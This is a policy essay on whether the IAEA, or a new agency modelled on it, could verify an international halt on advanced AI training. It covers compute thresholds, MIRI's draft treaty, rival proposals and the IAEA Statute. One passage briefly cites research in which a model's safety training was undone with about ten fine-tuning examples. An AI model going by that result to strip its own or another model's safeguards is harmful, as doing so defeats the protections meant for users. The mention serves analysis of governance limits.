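# Giving AI Verification to the IAEA or Founding a New Organization to Halt Advanced AI

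## What does the IAEA do, and what would an AI halt need?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often point to it as a model. One such limit is an AI halt, an international agreement to stop training AI systems above a set level while keeping less dangerous systems available. States would be unlikely to stop unless they could tell whether their rivals had stopped too, so a halt would need a verification body, or "halt organization".

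That body could be the IAEA itself or a new organization modeled on it. The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers both, although they differ legally and in who would be in control.

### The agency and its organs

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while guarding against its military use, because some of the material used for electricity and medicine can also go into a bomb. The agency helps its members apply nuclear techniques in energy, health, farming and water supply, and it runs the checks known as safeguards. Most of its staff do not work on inspection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit group, counts some 2,560 employees in six departments (NTI, 2021). The IAEA's brochure on safeguards lists almost 850 people in the Department of Safeguards, with a core group of just over 275 inspectors.

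All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, which approves the budget and votes on changes to the agency's founding treaty, the Statute. Between those meetings, the Board of Governors makes the main decisions. It has 35 member states and meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Policy-making Bodies* page. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference elects states to the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The Board approves safeguards agreements and decides whether a state has broken one. It also chooses the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, by a two-thirds majority, subject to the General Conference's approval. The Director General runs the staff, including the inspectorate.

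IAEA inspectors can enter a country only if it has concluded a safeguards agreement with the agency. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had one in force on 30 June 2025. Most of them concluded one because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to place all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The NPT treats China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States differently because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five volunteer some or all of their civilian facilities, and the agency selects a few to inspect. An AI halt could hardly make the same exception, since the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both among the five.

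In the ordinary safeguards cycle, a state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, announces transfers in advance and gives the IAEA the design of each facility. Inspectors then check those declarations against the facility's records and the material itself, which they count, weigh and measure. The IAEA likens this to a bank audit. Seals and cameras stay in place between visits. Analysts at headquarters compare the results with satellite images and other open sources, and the agency reports its conclusions to the Board once a year. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals.

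Inspectors have to establish that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. Completeness is harder to establish, because the accounts at a declared plant can balance while a secret stock is kept elsewhere. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, routine inspections reach only certain points in declared facilities. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, widens inspectors' access. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, it gives them access to every building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and to uranium mines and waste sites. It also requires the state to report on its fuel-cycle research and on its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment.

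### From a declaration to the Security Council

North Korea is an example of the whole sequence. It joined the NPT in 1985, and its safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its initial report on its nuclear material, and inspections began that month.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how inspectors checked North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea had stated that all its declared plutonium came from a single round of reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste. If both had come from one round, their characteristics should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel. By July it was clear that they did not. North Korea might therefore hold undeclared plutonium, and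 the agency could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

The IAEA wanted to examine two sites at North Korea's Nyongbyon nuclear centre that it believed were connected with nuclear waste. Officials briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and saw a building under military control. Later information suggested that the building had another level below ground, which they had not seen. North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. In February 1993 the Director General asked for a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allows when the state's information and routine inspections are not enough. North Korea refused this too, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

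On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that any had. The Board reported the non-compliance to all members of the agency and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, as the Statute requires. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply on 11 May, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

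The IAEA cannot impose sanctions or force its way into a building. Wasil and colleagues describe it as a supplier of information to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action. The most the IAEA's Board did on its own was withhold a benefit, when it suspended all technical assistance to North Korea except medical aid in June 1994. North Korea gave up its IAEA membership three days later.

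The Board also has some discretion over when to report non-compliance to the Security Council. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, according to a report by the IAEA (2025). The Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found Iran in non-compliance but put off the report to the Security Council. The Board ordered that report only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) calls sanctions unlikely because Russia and China, which had no veto on the Board, each have one in the Security Council.

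### Why a halt would limit compute

Developers produce a modern AI system by training it. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, step by step, until its output fits a very large body of data. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Almost all of it is simple arithmetic, so developers can measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The largest runs use many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. These chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with power and cooling. The computing power they provide is called "compute".

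The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization, published a draft treaty for a halt in November 2025. MIRI believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, so its draft is strict. MIRI's *Summary* also gives a practical reason for controlling compute that does not depend on that forecast. Chips are easier to monitor than software because they are physical objects and very few companies can supply them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even an agreement with much looser limits would need something that inspectors can find and count.

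A compute threshold is a limit, stated in FLOP or in number of chips, above which a rule applies. MIRI's draft uses both units. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. For post-training, the further training of an existing model, the prohibition would start at 10²³. These limits are low by current standards. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, which is ten times the level where the ban would begin. The draft's hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a common NVIDIA AI chip), which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Any larger group of connected chips would have to move into a monitored facility.

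The two limits work together. The compute used in a run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the duration. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training number format, so 16 of them perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week, and a run of 10²⁴ takes about two years. Real runs take longer, because chips seldom work at full speed. The owner of a cluster just under the hardware limit could therefore pass the monitoring threshold fairly quickly but would need years to complete a prohibited run. If inspectors can account for the large clusters, they do not have to visit every small one. Developers could try to get around this by joining many small clusters over a network, and the draft restricts research into such distributed training.

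A more basic weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the compute used to train a system, not what the system can do. As algorithms improve, developers get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed limit protects less each year. MIRI's draft therefore lets the halt organization revise the thresholds and restricts research that would make training much more efficient. The research restrictions would be considerably harder to verify than the revised thresholds, since research can take place with little equipment.

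### The jobs of a halt organization

MIRI's draft assigns most of the work to a Coalition Technical Body, under an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The table compares six of these jobs with what the IAEA does today.

| Job | In the MIRI draft | Does the IAEA do this for nuclear material? |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips and data centres | States gather large clusters into monitored facilities; the Technical Body tracks chip production and sales | Yes. States report stocks, transfers and facility designs |
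| Check declarations | Developers report the code, data and expected FLOP of larger runs; the Technical Body checks how chips are running | Yes. Inspectors audit records and measure material |
| Search for undeclared sites | Short-notice "challenge" inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence | In part. Its rights are much wider where a state has accepted the Additional Protocol |
| Update thresholds | The Technical Body revises limits; its head can make emergency changes for up to 30 days | In part. The Board can revise model agreements, but states must accept the new text |
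| Judge violations | The Executive Council decides | Yes. The Board decides |
| Protect secrets | Staff review sensitive data under supervision at the developer's own site | Yes, for nuclear and commercial information |

The row on thresholds shows a large difference in how quickly the rules must change. In 2005 the Board tightened a standard protocol that spares states with little or no nuclear material from most safeguards procedures. Each state had to agree to the change separately, and in June 2024 the IAEA counted 18 that still had the old text. Nuclear safeguards can tolerate such delays partly because the properties of uranium and plutonium do not change, but a halt organization would be of little use if it took 19 years to revise a FLOP limit.

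Protecting secrets is another difficulty. The IAEA already deals with states that want to keep inspectors out of sensitive places. In 1993 it told North Korea that a site's military status did not exempt it from inspection, and offered to discuss arrangements to ease security concerns. But the code and data behind an AI system are valuable in themselves and easy to copy, so an inspector who reads them to check a declaration has also seen what the developer most wants to protect.

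The draft would also have a halt organization act as a regulator, a job with no real counterpart at the IAEA. Larger training runs would need approval from both US and Chinese inspectors on site, and the Technical Body could pause a run if its findings were alarming. A facility would have to shut down if nobody could verify what its chips were doing. IAEA inspectors report what they find, but they do not license reactors or switch them off. Experience of nuclear inspection would therefore prepare a halt organization for only part of its work.

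### Four ways to assign the work

The most direct option is mandate expansion, or giving AI verification to the IAEA itself. The Board, the Director General and the Department of Safeguards would become responsible for chips and data centres as well as nuclear material. States wrote the IAEA's Statute for atomic energy, so they might have to amend it.

States could also put the rules for AI in a separate treaty and have the IAEA check compliance. The NPT works in roughly this way, since it names the agency as its inspectorate although the agency is not a party to it. Similarly, under the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea, the IAEA monitored a freeze on North Korean reactors with its Board's authorization. The parties to an AI treaty could choose their own thresholds and membership, and might judge violations themselves. Both precedents concern nuclear facilities,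 however, and neither settles whether the agency could accept work on computing.

An IAEA-style agency would be a new body that copies some of the IAEA's design but is legally separate from it. The closest existing example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Wasil and colleagues note that its designers modelled it on the IAEA. It has a conference of all its members, an Executive Council of 41 states, a Director-General and its own inspectors, but it operates under a different treaty.

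Finally, states could verify one another and share only a small coordinating office. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia sent their own inspectors to each other's bases and watched each other by satellite. A joint commission dealt with disputes by consensus, and no international inspectorate took part.

A proposal can combine features of these options. MIRI's proposed Technical Body would have a Director-General and specialized divisions, much like an IAEA-style agency. But the United States and China would also conduct verification through their own intelligence services, and either could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Its independence would depend on how much work those two governments delegated to it.

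## Who wants an IAEA for AI, and what do they mean?

Company executives, academics, diplomats and the UN Secretary-General have called for something like an IAEA for AI, but they disagree about what it should do. Most want a new organization, and none of their proposals would give the work to the IAEA itself. Their supporters mostly want AI development to continue under common safety rules, and none of the proposals includes a halt.

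### How the phrase spread

The comparison with nuclear institutions is older than ChatGPT. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including one from 2021 in which Simon Chesterman used nuclear governance as a model.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brought the idea to a wide audience in May 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that the country needed a new agency to license the development of large AI models, Quartz reported. A week later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body for "superintelligence", meaning AI more intelligent than people. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* quotes them as saying the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" for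 such projects.

Their proposed authority would cover every project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely a company deployed a system and set the system's level of security. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable, and that companies could start voluntarily before governments made the rules binding. Unlike the IAEA, an authority with these powers would be a regulator.

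In the same post, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued against trying to stop superintelligence. They called stopping it "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls each year and a growing number of groups are trying. It would take something like a global surveillance regime, they wrote, and even that might fail. But their own proposal would need a good deal of surveillance too. An authority that tests every project above a compute threshold has to find those projects first, as a halt organization would. A halt would be harder to police mainly because its limits would be lower and developers would have more reason to hide.

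Support from outside the industry followed within weeks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed an AI agency modeled on the IAEA in June 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also lists the Pope as an early supporter, but finds that nobody had yet worked out the idea in any detail.

Political leaders also used similar language to ask for quite different organizations. Nabil points out in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states share research without inspections. Nabil thinks most leaders who spoke of a global agency, including Guterres, had in mind a body to oversee advanced AI and its risks.

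### Plans for a new agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has filled in much of the missing detail. His International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI (the largest and most capable models), monitor whether companies and states met them, and spread the technology's benefits. The last task is modeled on the IAEA's promotion of atomic energy. Belfield says explicitly that the agency would promote frontier development and not try to prevent it.

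The agency would grow out of work that governments already do, in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, evaluate the newest systems.
2. The institutes share data and carry out tests together.
3. States agree on common standards at international AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by comparing what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings. Remote cryptographic checks follow on a trial basis.
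5. Auditors visit data centres, partly to confirm that nobody has tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

Inspections come last in this sequence. Belfield defends the slow start by pointing to the IAEA, whose first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. A halt could not follow the same order, because each side would want inspectors in place before it gave up its largest training runs.

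To give states a reason to join, Belfield adds a "Secure Chips Agreement", a counterpart to the NPT. Only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The offer is attractive because countries need those chips to train frontier models. Under a halt, nobody could use them for that, so the reward would shrink to chips for permitted work, and states would need another reason to accept inspection.

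The thresholds also differ. Belfield would apply extra scrutiny to training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, while MIRI's draft would ban runs at 10²⁴. Governments intend to raise the 10²⁶ threshold as models grow, so that it still covers only a few of the largest, whereas the limit in a halt would have to fall. Under Belfield's scheme, national regulators might come to require approval before a frontier run and refuse it if the risk was too high, but each government would decide case by case.

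Belfield contrasts this agency with an International AI Organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues in 2023, which would be modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and would certify whole jurisdictions. An IAEA-style agency would look at individual companies and data centres, and might inspect them itself. Belfield regards the difference as one of degree, but it would matter a good deal under a halt, because certifying a national regulator would do little to reassure a rival who suspects that the government is running a secret project.

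Mark Robinson, a science diplomacy adviser at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would start with an agreement between the two leading powers, the United States and China, on AI in nuclear command systems. RegulatingAI Podcast's *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency* (2025) reports that he hopes for this agreement possibly by 2028. If it built enough trust, it could expand into a UN-backed International AI Agency with its own director general and board of governors. The agency has no proposed date.

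Robinson suggests an initial staff of around 70, about a quarter the size of the IAEA's core group of inspectors. A body that small could advise governments and help them agree on standards, but it could hardly monitor the world's data centres. Robinson accepts that verification would be far harder than for uranium, because algorithms are intangible and keep changing. He cites the ITER fusion project, in which the United States, China and Russia share intellectual property, as evidence that rivals can cooperate. The ITER agreement took 20 years to negotiate. That delay may be tolerable for a research project, but a halt would have to take effect before developers built the systems it was meant to prevent.

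Some people who want AI to spread more freely also use the IAEA as a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defends open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting them leaves poorer countries dependent on a few foreign cloud companies and drives use into places where nobody supervises it. The paper cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States and about 15% in China. To make open models safer, Gomes wants a multilateral body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, supported by chips that can prove what they are running.

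Gomes also describes a danger that limits on large training runs would not remove. Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten training examples, for under 20 cents. Nobody could detect a job that small by counting chips, so a halt organization would have little control over what people did with models already in circulation.

### Looser proposals in 2026

By May 2026 OpenAI was asking for something much lighter than the authority its founders had described three years earlier. DigitalToday, a South Korean news site relaying a report by Cryptopolitan, describes a proposal by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global policy. Lehane wanted the United States to lead in linking its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, with other countries' AI safety agencies. China could take part. Lehane saw President Trump's upcoming meeting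 with President Xi in Beijing as an opportunity to start.

Lehane cited the IAEA as an example of a higher-level body that connects national regulators, a description that leaves out the IAEA's own inspections and its Board's judgments. Under his plan, governments would hold the power to intervene. He asked the US government to require tests before companies deploy the most powerful models, which would regulate their release but not their training.

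Guterres has also moved away from the language of 2023. In September 2026 he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). A few days later he used his last address to the General Assembly to press leaders to regulate AI, as Slodkowski reported in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). On 24 November he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework for managing them with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted countries to develop the framework within a year, Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

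Independent oversight could mean either inspectors or a panel of experts who review government reports. Guterres named no agency, and he mentioned nuclear energy only alongside aviation and medicine, as industries that people trust because someone held the makers to account. He repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but it would not cover the training of frontier models.

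For the wider task, he pointed to two existing UN initiatives. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, academics and civil society, and met for two days in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). Both could help states agree on what an inspectorate should look for, but neither is itself an inspectorate.

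Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the proposal will depend on his successor. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that one candidate, the Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat Ivonne A-Baki, wants states to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons. She also told AFP that the United States and China must agree on the technology's future, according to the version of the interview in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). Her call for nuclear-style regulation is hard to turn into an institution, since the NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

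The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, made a broader comparison. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. For nuclear weapons, the IAEA inspects, whereas for infectious diseases, the World Health Organization mostly advises states and coordinates their responses. The comparison supports international action on AI, but it does not settle which kind of body should take charge or whether development should stop.

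### Does anyone want the IAEA itself?

The table sorts the more specific proposals by the four ways to assign the work, with MIRI's draft for comparison.

| Proposal | Closest option | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and colleagues, 2023 | IAEA-style agency, with a regulator's powers | Inspecting and restricting superintelligence projects, without stopping them |
| Belfield | IAEA-style agency | Standards, monitoring and wider access |
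| Mark Robinson, 2025 | IAEA-style agency, after a US–China agreement | Shared governance, starting small |
| Gomes | IAEA-style agency, loosely | Safer open-weight models |
| OpenAI (Lehane), 2026 | Coordinating office for national agencies | Common testing |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Left open | Common baselines and independent oversight |
| MIRI, 2025 | Mixture of an IAEA-style agency and verification by states | A halt |

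None of them chose mandate expansion, and nobody proposed a separate AI treaty with the IAEA as its inspectorate, although Guterres's wording would leave room for one. It is hard to prove that no serious advocate exists, and Hatz's review cannot settle the point because it left out works that argue for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. But if a government or a well-known expert has asked for mandate expansion, the request has had no visible influence on the debate.

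This is not much of an argument against the option. Most of these people wanted a body that would test AI models or write safety standards, and nuclear inspectors have no special skill in either. Tracking chips and checking declarations at data centres are closer to what the IAEA already does. The agency might therefore be better suited to a halt than to the purposes its admirers had in mind.

Support for an IAEA for AI also should not be counted as support for an organization to halt AI. The OpenAI founders rejected a halt, the agency Belfield proposes would promote frontier AI, and Gomes wants open models to remain available. All of them might object if states asked such an agency to enforce a ban.

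### The case for using existing UN bodies

Some experts think that a single AI agency of any kind would be a mistake. Ryan Nabil, director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a US think tank, argued around the end of 2023 that the risks of AI fall into fields that have little in common. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition threatens civil liberties, and the concentration of AI in a few countries is a problem of economic development. An agency responsible for all of them would have a vague mandate and a divided membership.

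Nabil would have the UN set up working groups to identify where it has an advantage, and then start AI programmes within the bodies that already cover those fields. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) could do more on technical standards. Other bodies could help developing countries to assess risks and write their own rules. Nabil prefers voluntary frameworks and civilian uses at first, because the major powers disagree most about security. As evidence, Nabil cites the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Although the resolution was not binding, five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China.

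A halt organization would have a narrow mandate, so the objection to a vague one does not apply. It would enforce limits on compute and could leave facial recognition and economic development to others. Nabil's point about disagreement is a more serious objection. If governments cannot agree on a non-binding text about weapons, they are unlikely to accept inspectors in their most valuable data centres. Belfield is more hopeful, arguing that the key states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security and that tests of new models will supply firmer evidence. But a state that accepts the threat may still prefer to stay ahead of its rivals.

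The ITU could have a supporting role in a halt. States would need common ways to count FLOP on chips that use different number formats and to identify each chip. This work is close to what a standards body does. But the ITU's standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law, and it does not inspect facilities for compliance.

Nabil prefers existing institutions but does not extend that preference to the IAEA, and considers a body like it a poor fit for AI because private companies lead the field and many of the inputs to AI are digital. Nabil asks UN agencies to learn to deal with AI within their own areas. For the IAEA, that would cover AI in nuclear power plants or in its own inspections, but not data centres.

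### What the IAEA's Director General thinks

Rafael Grossi has shown little enthusiasm for global rules on AI. In RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), an interview published on 7 July, he said that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought the world of algorithms was so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States, and he asked how anyone could put all of that into one bag and pretend to govern it. The Russian headline, which translates as "Grossi opposed global control over artificial intelligence", is somewhat stronger than his quoted words.

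Grossi preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria. He wanted to work with the leading AI companies to get certain minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. He said he was optimistic about AI in general. A day later, RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026) reported his view that the final decision must stay with humans as AI develops.

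His doubts are about governing algorithms. A halt would mostly avoid that problem by limiting compute, although any restrictions on research would still raise it. His alternative would also be too weak for a halt, because a company's guarantee binds only that company, and states would also want to know about secret government projects.

Grossi neither offered the IAEA for the work nor ruled it out. He could not have committed the agency in an interview, because its member states would have to decide whether to take on a new task of this size. He appears to have made no further public statement on global AI governance by early December 2026.

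Grossi may soon leave the IAEA, as he is a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General. He came second in a recent Security Council straw poll, with nine votes in favour and four against, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). Analysts told Al Jazeera that China and Russia, which can each veto a candidate, were unlikely to support someone so close to Washington. The Council had not agreed on anyone by 4 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). If Grossi won, the framework that Guterres requested would pass to a Secretary-General who doubts that anyone can govern AI globally, and the IAEA would need a new Director General, who might view the idea differently.

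## Would the IAEA's Statute have to be amended?

The Statute would probably have to be amended, because it gives the IAEA powers over atomic energy, and training an AI system is not a use of atomic energy. However, one clause is loose enough to support the opposite view. If the Statute already allows AI verification, 18 votes on the 35-member Board could be enough to accept the work; otherwise, at least 121 governments would have to ratify an amendment.

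### What the Statute lets the agency do

Under Article II of the Statute, the agency's purpose is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose.

Article III lists the functions that serve this purpose. Most of them involve helping states with peaceful nuclear research, materials, training and information. Article III.A.5 covers safeguards. It lets the agency check whatever it supplies or supervises itself. It also lets the parties to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" request safeguards, and lets a single state request them on "any of that State's activities in the field of atomic energy". The founders expected the agency to store nuclear material and distribute it to members, and Article IX still contains rules for its depots. That role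 stayed small, so nearly all of today's inspections rest on requests from states.

Under Article XII, once safeguards apply, the agency can examine a facility's design, require operating records and call for progress reports. Its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. These rights are much broader than those used in a routine inspection, because the agency's agreement with each state narrows them in practice.

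Nearly all these rights serve a nuclear purpose. Operators keep records so that the agency can account for uranium, thorium and plutonium. Inspectors may see places and data as needed to account for these materials, confirm that there is no military use and check any other conditions in the agreement. An inspector who wanted a computer cluster's logs would have to rely on those "other conditions", because the logs contain no information about nuclear materials.

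### Does Article III.A.5 already cover AI?

If the United States and China signed an AI halt and both asked the IAEA to verify it, the halt would be a bilateral arrangement and the parties would have made the request that the clause requires. The words "in the field of atomic energy" come at the end of the clause, after the part about a single state's activities, and grammatically apply only to that part. On this reading, a single state may request safeguards only on its nuclear activities, but two states together may request them on anything they have agreed.

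Other parts of the Statute give this some support. The agency's power over what it supplies covers "other materials", equipment and information as well as fissionable material. The "other conditions" in Article XII could in principle include a compute threshold. The Board has also extended safeguards beyond uranium and plutonium without amending the Statute, when it approved the Additional Protocol's reports on research and equipment.

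But the clause permits only "safeguards", and a halt may need something else. Under Article III.A.5, safeguards are meant to ensure that nobody uses an item "to further any military purpose". A halt would forbid a company to train a very large commercial chatbot, which has no military purpose, but would allow an army to train a small targeting system. Counting FLOP would verify a halt, but it would not serve the aim the Statute gives safeguards.

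The broad reading also leads to absurd results in the next paragraph of the Statute. Article III.A.6 has the same structure, and lets the agency apply safety standards to operations under "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" or to one state's activities in the field of atomic energy. If the reference to atomic energy limits only the single state's activities, France and Italy could ask the IAEA to apply its safety standards to a railway tunnel. It is hard to believe the drafters meant this. They more likely thought the limit was too obvious to repeat, because every function in the treaty concerned atomic energy.

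A determined lawyer could try two other clauses. Article XX defines "source material" as natural and depleted uranium, thorium, certain substances containing them, and any other material the Board may determine. The Board could try to declare AI chips source material. But everything else on the list is a raw material for nuclear fuel, and a court would probably expect an addition to be one too.

Article III.B.1 requires the agency to act in line with UN policies for "safeguarded worldwide disarmament" and with agreements made under those policies. The clause opens with the words "In carrying out its functions", so it guides how the agency does its existing jobs and does not give it new ones. This counts against an argument supporters might make, that an AI halt would fall within the agency's work if the UN endorsed it as a disarmament measure.

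### What the International Court of Justice has decided

When the words of a treaty allow two readings, lawyers turn to its context and purpose. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, does the same with the founding treaties of international organizations. Its most useful decision on the limits of such organizations is *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which the World Health Organization (WHO) requested.

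In May 1993 the WHO's assembly asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. A UN agency can ask the Court for advice only if it is authorized to, its question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of its activities. The Court agreed that the WHO was authorized and that the question was legal, regardless of the politics behind the request. But it refused to give the opinion because it found too little connection between the question and the WHO's functions.

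According to the ICJ's summary, the WHO can deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons whether or not their use is lawful, so it did not need an answer on lawfulness to do its work. The Court also held that international organizations, unlike states, have no general competence. Under the "principle of speciality", they have the powers that states give them, and the limits of those powers depend on the common interests those states want them to promote.

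For the IAEA, that common interest is atomic energy and keeping it out of military use. An AI halt would pose a similar inspection problem but serve a different interest. The WHO was arguably more closely linked to the question it asked the Court than the IAEA would be to AI, since the WHO's assembly had pointed out that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion. The comparison is not exact, because the Court was deciding what the WHO could ask judges, not whether its staff could take on a new job. Judges might be more lenient if the states under inspection had all consented. Even so, the Court stated the principle for international organizations in general.

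International organizations have some powers that their founding treaties do not mention. The leading authority is the ICJ's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After several attacks on UN staff, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from the state responsible. The UN Charter does not expressly give the UN that right, but the Court held that the UN has the powers that arise "by necessary implication" because they are essential to its duties. The Court reasoned that the UN had to send people on dangerous missions, and that they could not work independently if they depended on their own governments for protection. The UN could therefore bring claims on their behalf.

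The same reasoning gives the IAEA many unwritten powers for its nuclear work. For example, it can buy satellite images, which nobody could have listed in 1956. But the test only allows an unwritten power that the organization needs to fulfil a duty it already has. The IAEA can inspect every reactor in the world without knowing how many FLOP a company used to train a model, so AI verification fails the test.

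Another sentence of the 1949 opinion gives advocates of expanding the IAEA's mandate a better argument. The Court wrote that an organization's rights depend on its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents and "developed in practice". If the IAEA's functions have grown in practice, perhaps they can grow again. *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, an analysis of the WHO case, describes sharp differences among the participating states over how far this can go. Some would allow organizations only the tasks that their founding documents spell out, plus whatever is absolutely necessary to carry them out.

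### How far the agency has grown without an amendment

Nuclear safety is a poor precedent for taking the agency into a new field without amending the Statute, because the Statute covered safety from the beginning. Article III.A.6 lets the agency set standards to protect health and limit danger to life and property. When states wanted binding duties for nuclear power plants, they left the Statute as it was and wrote a new treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). The agency convened the conference that adopted it, and its Director General receives the ratifications. The convention needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including 17 from states with a reactor that had already run.

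Nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, is a better example of growth. The Statute covers it only for material in the agency's own possession, in the rules on depots. The agency now helps states protect their material too, and the IAEA lists a report on nuclear security among the papers for its 2025 General Conference. Members allowed this expansion without amending the Statute, though it addressed a new threat to the same uranium and plutonium the agency already dealt with.

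The IAEA's work on infectious disease has the weakest link to atomic energy. The agency supplies laboratories with machines for PCR, a method of copying genetic material until there is enough to identify a virus. In September 2025 its Director General told the Board that it had sent some of these machines, along with tools for measuring radiation, to the parts of Ukraine affected by the destruction of the Kakhovka dam (IAEA, 2025). Early forms of PCR used radioactive markers, but modern machines mostly use fluorescent dyes. Although the link is now largely historical, it still gives the agency a reason to treat the work as part of its remit.

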